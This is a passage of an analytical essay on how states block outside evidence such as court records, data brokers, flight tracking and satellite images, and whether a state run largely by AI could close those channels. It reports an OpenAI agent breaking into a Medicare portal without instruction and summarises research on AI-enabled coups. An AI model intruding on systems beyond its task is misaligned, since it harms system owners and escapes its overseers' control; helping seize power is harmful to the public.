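China's courts have also published fewer judgments for Chinese readers, posting about 19 million on the national database in 2020 and about 5 million in 2023. Nobody outside the courts can replace the missing judgments, because evidence such as photographs doesn't show why judges convicted someone.

A foreign researcher can sometimes get round a block by asking someone in China to look up a record, but that has become more dangerous. In March 2023 police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American company that investigates businesses for clients, and detained five Chinese employees. China released them only in 2025. A counter-espionage law that took effect in July 2023 widened the definition of spying to include obtaining documents and data that concern national security. The definition is vague enough that a cautious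 person might refuse to look up a company's owner.

### Russia's campaign against data sellers

Russia has had more trouble controlling records because many officials and phone company employees can look them up. After Bellingcat named the men who had followed Navalny, Russian investigators charged a police officer in Samara over flight data about them. Selling such records was already illegal, but the trade continued.

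In December 2024 a new article of Russia's criminal code made it a crime to collect, use or transfer illegally obtained personal data. The most serious cases, such as those involving an organised group, carry up to ten years in prison. A buyer who keeps the data can also commit the offence. Eye of God, one of the best-known search services on Telegram, suspended operations in 2025, and some brokers moved abroad. Russian police can't easily arrest a broker in another country, but they can still arrest the clerk who supplies him. The law will probably reduce the number of sellers and raise prices, which would hurt a small newsroom more than a foreign intelligence service.

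Russia also punishes the investigators. In 2022 it banned Bellingcat and The Insider as "undesirable" organisations, so anyone in Russia who works with them risks prosecution. That December it put Grozev on its wanted list. In 2025 a court in London jailed six Bulgarians who had spied for Russia. Members of the group had followed Grozev across Europe and discussed kidnapping or killing him.

The Russian authorities have removed public data too. In 2016 Navalny's researchers noticed that the property register listed the prosecutor general's two sons as LSDU3 and YFYaU9. Such codes showed investigators whom officials wanted to protect. Since March 2023 the register has hidden every owner's name from strangers unless the owner agrees to show it, so investigators no longer get that clue. The Chinese map company Baidu inadvertently gave them a similar clue when it covered the camps in Xinjiang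 with grey tiles.

### Hiding aircraft in the United States

American restrictions on flight tracking are milder and easier to evade, because aircraft broadcast their own positions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supplies flight data to tracking websites. An owner can ask the FAA to block a plane, and websites that use the agency's data must then hide that plane. The website ADS-B Exchange still shows blocked planes, because it collects signals from volunteers' receivers and doesn't depend on the FAA's data.

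Private owners can also use temporary identifying codes on flights within the United States. Since March 2025 they have been able to ask the FAA to hide their names and addresses from its public aircraft register. The loss of ownership records may be more serious, because volunteers can follow a plane without official help but need records to find out who owns it. The investigators who exposed the CIA's rendition flights relied on such records to find its shell companies.

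Under a 2019 rule, government aircraft on sensitive missions may stop broadcasting their positions. Sometimes a plane's transponder still replies to radar signals, and volunteers can then locate the plane by comparing when the reply reaches receivers at different distances from it. Four receivers are generally enough. If the crew switches the transponder off, the volunteers receive no signal from it.

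These limits haven't stopped people from tracking deportations. Human Rights First was still publishing monthly counts of ICE flights in October 2026, though it couldn't rely on flight-tracking websites alone.

### When closure works

A government's chance of blocking a source of evidence depends on how many suppliers it has to control and whether they decide independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each satellite company has an 80% chance of agreeing to withhold its images. If only one company has them, as in Afghanistan in 2001, the government succeeds 80% of the time. If five companies have them and decide independently, all five agree only 33% of the time. But if four of the five depend on the same customer and always make the same choice, the government's chance rises to 64%. A long list of companies can therefore make the evidence seem harder to block than it is.

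In 2026 Washington had great influence over the American companies and some over Europe. The EU granted Washington's request for a delay over the Gulf of Oman in only seven weeks, although every member state had to agree. Washington had no such influence over China, Russia or Iran, which makes rival governments useful to investigators, but each exposes only its opponents. The Chinese company MizarVision published pictures of American bases during the war, but a Chinese company is unlikely to publish pictures of a new camp in Xinjiang.

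More suppliers would help if some of them didn't depend on defence contracts. Greer's non-profit group, Common Space, wants to launch a satellite for journalists and aid workers, based outside American control and without government funding. It still has to find a suitable country and raise the money. Public sources may also be shrinking. The Trump administration has withdrawn funding for the next satellite in NASA's long-running Landsat programme and told the agency to study whether private companies could take over the work. Those companies might then face the same pressure as Planet.

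Governments have the most control over data that they alone produce. When Chinese courts stop publishing judgments, no foreign competitor can sell them instead, and the government doesn't have to persuade a company to cooperate. The main drawback is that other people need the records too. Investors want to know who owns a company, and a county that keeps its building tenders secret will probably get fewer bids. A government can limit the problem by showing the records only to approved companies, but each of those companies then has a copy that someone could leak or steal.

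## Whether a state run largely by AI could close these channels

The governments that have tried to restrict outside evidence so far have often failed because they employ huge numbers of people. Local officials in Xinjiang publicly advertised for camp builders, and Russian clerks sold colleagues' phone records. The claim is that a state run largely by AI could avoid such failures and close the outside channels too.

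A state run largely by AI would still have human rulers, but its agencies would use AI for most of the work that officials do now, such as drafting orders, choosing whom to investigate, watching cameras and filing the results. No government has gone that far, so any conclusion about such a state is partly a forecast.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by the research organisation Forethought, sets out the main worry. Even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. If AI could do those jobs, a leader could replace the people with systems loyal to one person, and could, for example, develop new weapons without staff who might blow the whistle. The paper is about seizing power rather than keeping secrets, and it assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts. Forethought also expects strong pressure to make government AI follow the law. If that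 pressure succeeds, the software may refuse some of the orders that a leaker would have exposed.

A state run largely by AI would need more than obedient software to shut down open-source investigation and leaks of hacked data. It would also have to leave fewer traces, keep hackers out of its files, control what it publishes, and make people doubt information from other sources. Its efforts would have to be more effective than investigators' use of AI against it.

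### Fewer people, fewer traces

Employees' private lives have supplied some of the best outside evidence. The FSB officers who followed Alexey Navalny bought plane tickets, parked their cars and switched on their own phones, and soldiers revealed the locations of bases by recording their runs. Software does none of these things, so if AI systems had followed Navalny through street cameras and phone data, Bellingcat would have had no passenger lists to compare. These cases support the idea that using fewer staff for surveillance and planning would leave fewer traces.

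The case that a state run largely by AI could close these channels is much weaker for anything a government does to people physically. A person or machine would still have had to put the nerve agent on Navalny's clothes, and a laboratory would still have found it. If robots had guarded the compound near Shufu, satellite images would still have shown its walls, and families would still have wondered where the detainees were.

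The software also needs computers, which are hard to hide in large numbers. Epoch AI, a group that researches trends in AI, keeps an open database of the biggest AI data centres. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that companies had disclosed little about the real capacity of these sites. According to its *Methodology*, the researchers find sites through news reports and satellite images, look for details in permits and company statements, and use models to estimate each site's power and computing capacity.

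Cooling equipment is one of the most useful clues. AI data centres produce so much heat that the equipment spreads around the buildings or across their roofs, as TechSpot explains, and a satellite can photograph it there. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling capacity limits how much computing the site can do. If an analyst counts 200 cooling units that can each remove 1.5 megawatts of heat, the machines inside can't use much more than 300 megawatts for long, and may use much less if some of the units are spares.

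Epoch AI's researchers still relied partly on information from the companies. At Colossus 2, a site near Memphis owned by Elon Musk's xAI, they could see that the gas turbines looked connected. But 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that they also used Musk's tweets to arrive at their figure of 110,000 working chips. In November 2025 their database covered only about 15% of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. A secretive state would not publish permits or tweets, so outsiders might find its data centres but would know less about their capacity.

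A state run largely by AI might not need a large data centre. Suppose it replaces 100,000 officials, and each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts including cooling. If it needs one chip per official, the chips would use 150 megawatts, which would require a large and conspicuous site. If one chip can do the work of 50 officials, they would use 3 megawatts and could fit inside an ordinary office building or go unnoticed in a commercial data centre. Nobody knows how many officials one chip could replace, but the number will probably rise as chips and software improve. Photographs of a data centre also can't show whether its software is processing tax returns or choosing people to arrest.

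Machine logs would replace some of what human staff used to remember. A ruler who relies on AI has a strong reason to keep records of what it did, if only to check that it obeyed. Such records can reveal things nobody noticed at the time. In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to the American company OpenAI broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the company had identified the incident by August, after a review covering billions of past agent runs. But logs are internal records, so satellite images can't capture them. Courts and prosecutors can demand them, as Italian prosecutors did with the spyware server at AISI, and a hacker may be able to steal them.

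AI can be careless too. In one incident, an agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a computer system, though nobody is known to have told it to. A government's own agents might make the same mistake with a foreign company's systems, and the company could then publish what it found. One incident can't show how often this would happen.

### Keeping hackers out

Hacked archives have supplied the orders and names that traces couldn't, so good security would close the most informative of the outside channels.

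The best evidence that AI could provide such security comes from Project Glasswing. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began giving a model called Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find weaknesses before attackers did. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. By October the project's total for April to July had reached at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

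Flaws can remain unpatched after they are found. By late May, the maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The company pointed out that the usual 90-day deadline was still some way off and that it had probably missed some patches in its count. But it also admitted that the maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details.

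A government that owned its software could fix flaws without waiting for volunteers. Anthropic reports that its customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code. An automated state could presumably do the same continuously.

A state run largely by AI might eventually run out of flaws to fix in its software. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms when it examined curl, a widely used data-transfer program that is among the most heavily checked in the world. Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found nearly everything Mythos could. It is also weak evidence that enough checking can make a program very hard to break into. But curl is small, and a ministry runs thousands of programs that its staff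 and suppliers have set up in different ways.

Epoch AI's review also gives a reason to think that attackers gained more from Mythos than defenders did, at least at first. The review combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured how well a model can exploit a known flaw, and put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The evidence that Mythos was much better at finding flaws was weaker, because Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found as many flaws with a budget like that. An attacker needs to exploit a flaw, while a defender mainly needs to find it and fix it. (Defenders get some benefit too, because a working attack proves that a suspected flaw is real.)

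Hackers using AI had success against governments in late 2026. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency had dealt with intrusions at federal, state and local offices but wouldn't say how many. Canadian officials described cases in which hackers took less than three hours from choosing a target to gaining high-level access. On 4 December the *New York Times* reported that hackers linked to China had most likely used an AI tool to get into three American government systems: one at the FBI, one at the Agriculture Department, and an unclassified one that the CIA and other spy agencies use to analyse public information. *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (IANS, 2026) adds that nobody has established how serious the breaches were, and that China's embassy responded by condemning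 disinformation. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the FBI warned on 5 December that such campaigns had been hitting governments and police forces since at least October.

The Australian breach was milder. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the agent reached public and non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal, but that OpenAI found no evidence the agent had seen patients' records. A statistics website is also unlikely to be among a government's best-protected systems. However, Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that three other government systems might have been compromised.

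The government's response partly supports the claim that a state run largely by AI could close these channels. OpenAI emailed a warning on 10 September to an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed it the following afternoon, didn't start checking it until after the weekend, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. An agency run by AI would presumably have read the message within seconds.

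Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026), noted that the weaknesses in recent AI-driven attacks were all familiar, but that attackers could now exploit them more quickly, persistently and cheaply. This should encourage both attackers and defenders. Software that checked every government system every hour could find and fix familiar weaknesses, but many governments evidently weren't doing this at the end of 2026.

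None of these intrusions is known to have exposed any government wrongdoing, because spies usually keep what they steal to themselves. The intrusions show that outsiders can get in, but not that the public will learn anything. Hacktivists will probably have similar tools, though. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets a June warning from the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cybersecurity agencies to mean that governments can no longer keep these abilities away from people who would misuse them.

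Automation could also reduce the number of places from which a hacker can steal a file. A hacker obtained the speech in which China's police minister mentions Xi Jinping's order because a copy was on a county computer. The invented figures below show the effect of having fewer copies, assuming each system has the same chance of being breached and breaches are independent.

| | Yearly chance of a breach per system | Systems holding the file | Chance of at least one breach |
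|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff, ordinary security | 1% | 1,000 | Over 99.9% |
| Human staff, AI security | 0.1% | 1,000 | 63% |
| AI staff, AI security | 0.1% | 100 | 10% |

If a thousand offices hold the file, it is more likely than not to get out within a year, even with security ten times better. Cutting the number of offices matters as much as improving security. But the breaches may not be independent, because offices that run the same AI software share its undiscovered flaws. And a hacker who gets into one central system could take far more data than a county police station holds.

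### Screening and forgery

A government could also use AI to check everything it is about to publish. Xinjiang's tender notices, Baidu's grey map tiles and the coded names in Russia's property register all helped investigators because officials had not anticipated how outsiders would use them. An agency could ask a model what an investigator could infer from a notice by combining it with other public information. This is a forecast, but it requires little more than models can already do. However, builders and investors would still need much of the same information.

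A state can't screen what foreigners publish, but it can circulate forgeries alongside it. In the first days of the Iran war, the *Tehran Times*, a newspaper aligned with the Iranian government, posted two satellite images that supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar before and after its destruction. Chopra (2026) reported in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* that the comparison was an AI fake. According to AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, the first picture was a Google Maps image of a naval base in Bahrain, and the second showed buildings that were missing from the first. Google's detection tool also found the invisible watermark that Google's image generators add.

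Other fakes had similar faults. BBC Verify traced one to a genuine photograph from February 2025 because both showed the same vehicles parked in the same places, according to Jewish News' *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict*. Dawn's *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* reports that a picture of a supposed strike on a painted aircraft had gibberish coordinates. Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* notes that the real base is far larger than the one pictured.

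A careful government could avoid all of these mistakes. The checks also depended on genuine pictures for comparison. An old picture is enough to expose a fake made from it, but only a recent one can show whether a building is still standing. Forging images and withholding them therefore probably work better together. Planet began delaying its pictures of the Gulf in the same week that these fakes were spreading.

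Exposing a fake doesn't undo all the harm, because people can come to doubt real events. Al Jazeera, cited by AAP, reported that Iranian missiles did hit the base in Qatar. Anyone who wanted to deny the damage could point to a picture that fact-checkers had debunked. Five days into the war, people were wrongly flagging real images as false, according to EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines*.

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit of dismissing true evidence as fake. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned about real political scandals, and some then read a made-up reply in which the politician called the story false. The reply increased support for the politician and worked better than an apology or silence when participants had read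 about the scandal, but it had little effect when they had watched a video of it.

Forgeries also leave people unsure what to believe. In 2020 Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 people in Britain a fake video of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. Only about 16% were deceived, but a third weren't sure whether Obama had said it. About 28% of those who saw a full version that revealed the trick were unsure, compared with 35% to 37% of those who saw only the deceptive part. That is a modest difference from a single clip. Denials had a larger effect in the oil tanker experiments, though mostly when the evidence was weak.

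The liar's dividend is therefore real, but these experiments don't suggest that a government could escape every scandal by calling the evidence fake. They may understate the danger now, because the scandal experiments took place before anyone could make a convincing fake video in a few minutes. People who know how easy that has become may be much quicker to dismiss a real video.

Provenance standards are one possible defence. Under C2PA, a standard that several camera makers, software companies and news organisations support, a camera can attach a signed record of the time and device to a photograph. Editing software can add a record of later changes, and anyone can check whether the file has changed since. But social networks often strip out the record, and a camera will also sign a photograph of a forgery displayed on a screen. In 2025 Nikon withdrew its certificates after a photographer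 got one of its cameras to sign an image that it shouldn't have. A signed record may also help the police find the person who filmed them, so many witnesses will have good reason not to sign their videos. A government could then call those videos fake because they are unsigned.

Cross-checking can still expose forgeries, but AI has changed which checks are most useful. The MH17 judges could reasonably rule out that so many kinds of evidence had been forged in 2014, but a state with good AI can now produce many consistent forgeries in an afternoon. Agreement is still strong evidence if unconnected organisations recorded the material and the state couldn't alter their copies. A state could invent a burned village and a dozen witnesses, but it couldn't add the burn scar to last month's images in a European satellite archive without breaking into the archive.

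### Investigators with AI

The people on the outside have AI as well, and it makes the slowest parts of their work much faster.

Geolocation is the easiest of these to test, because the right answer is known. In 2023 a team at Stanford built PIGEON, a system that placed about 92% of street-level photographs in the right country and just over 40% within 25 kilometres of the right spot. In June 2025 Bellingcat tested 20 AI models on 25 travel photographs that its staff had never published. Three OpenAI models did better than Google Lens, the image search tool that many investigators used, but they still gave some wrong answers confidently.

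Current models are surely better than these older ones, but even the older error rates are tolerable if an investigator treats the model's answer as a place to check. If the model names the wrong town, the buildings in the video won't match the satellite image, and the investigator has lost a few minutes. The danger is greater when someone publishes the answer without checking it, or when the wrong place looks almost right.

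AI can also search satellite images for things nobody has reported. In 2023 the *New York Times* used it to look for the craters of 2,000-pound bombs in southern Gaza. The software found more than 1,600 possible craters, and reporters checked each one by hand. They threw out shadows, water towers and craters from earlier wars, and measured the rest. About one in eight, 208 in all, were big enough to have come from a 2,000-pound bomb. The reporters couldn't count the craters the software had missed, and said there were probably many more.

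Such a search would have helped in Xinjiang, where there were too many masked map tiles for reporters to examine them all. A model could have examined every tile, including those of the unmasked city centres, though it would have had the same trouble as the reporters in telling a camp from an ordinary prison.

Searching hacked archives is harder. In 2024 a Stanford-led team asked commercial AI tools that answer legal queries from a library of documents more than 200 questions. The tools gave false or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time. Newer models presumably do better, but in a large archive even a low error rate means many mistakes. Suppose 400 of the Mexican army's four million emails are evidence of a crime, and a model correctly flags 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 380 emails correctly and about 40,000 wrongly, so fewer than one in a hundred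 flagged emails would be evidence of a crime.

A second, equally good check of the flagged emails would leave about 360 real finds and 400 false alarms, which a small newsroom could read in a week. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes, and two copies of the same model may well misread the same army slang. A government that expected a break-in could also fill its servers with invented documents to waste investigators' time or trick them into publishing a falsehood. But its own AI would need some way to tell the real files from the decoys, and a hacker might steal that too.

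Governments could try to deny investigators the use of AI, as Washington denied them satellite images. An AI company with large defence contracts might agree to block certain searches. Open-weight models are much harder to control, because anyone can download them and run them on their own machines, and the developer can't take the copies back.

A government would probably have better models and far more computing power than any newsroom, and could use them to check in advance whether its secrets could be discovered. But once somebody abroad has stored an image or a database, investigators can search it again with later, better AI, and the government's computing power can't remove that advantage. Officials in 2019 could guess what a person would notice in a satellite picture of Xinjiang, but they couldn't predict what a model would find in it ten years later.

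### One state or several

A single state, however automated, controls only its own territory, companies and publications, so it can't switch off a rival's satellites, seize an exile's hard drive abroad or stop a foreign newspaper from printing. Iran published pictures of American bases that American companies were withholding, and an Icelandic company refused to take down the archive of American homeland security staff. But foreign governments can help a state suppress material, as German authorities did when they seized a DDoSecrets server at the FBI's request. Foreign sensors also can't detect a secret change to the rule that software uses to choose suspects.

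Several states working together could close off much more than one state could alone. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, so every commercial imaging satellite has a government that could restrict it. If the few countries whose companies sell sharp images agreed to block the publication of pictures of one another's prisons, investigators would have little left except blurry archive images and whatever people on the ground could film. AI would make the agreement easier to carry out, because software could check every image for forbidden sites before release.

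No such agreement is known to exist. The closest example is the European Union's one-day delay of images of the Gulf of Oman at Washington's request. Governments do sometimes protect each other from embarrassment, as when some voted at the United Nations against even debating Xinjiang. But they also gain a lot from exposing rivals, and two automated states could distrust each other as much as two ordinary ones.

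Open cheating on such an agreement would be easy to detect. If a Chinese company published pictures of a secret American prison, Washington would know the same day and could retaliate with pictures of its own. A government could instead publish the pictures under the name of an invented hacktivist, as Russian intelligence did with the Democratic Party's emails. Its partners would suspect it but might not be able to prove it, and the pictures would still be public.
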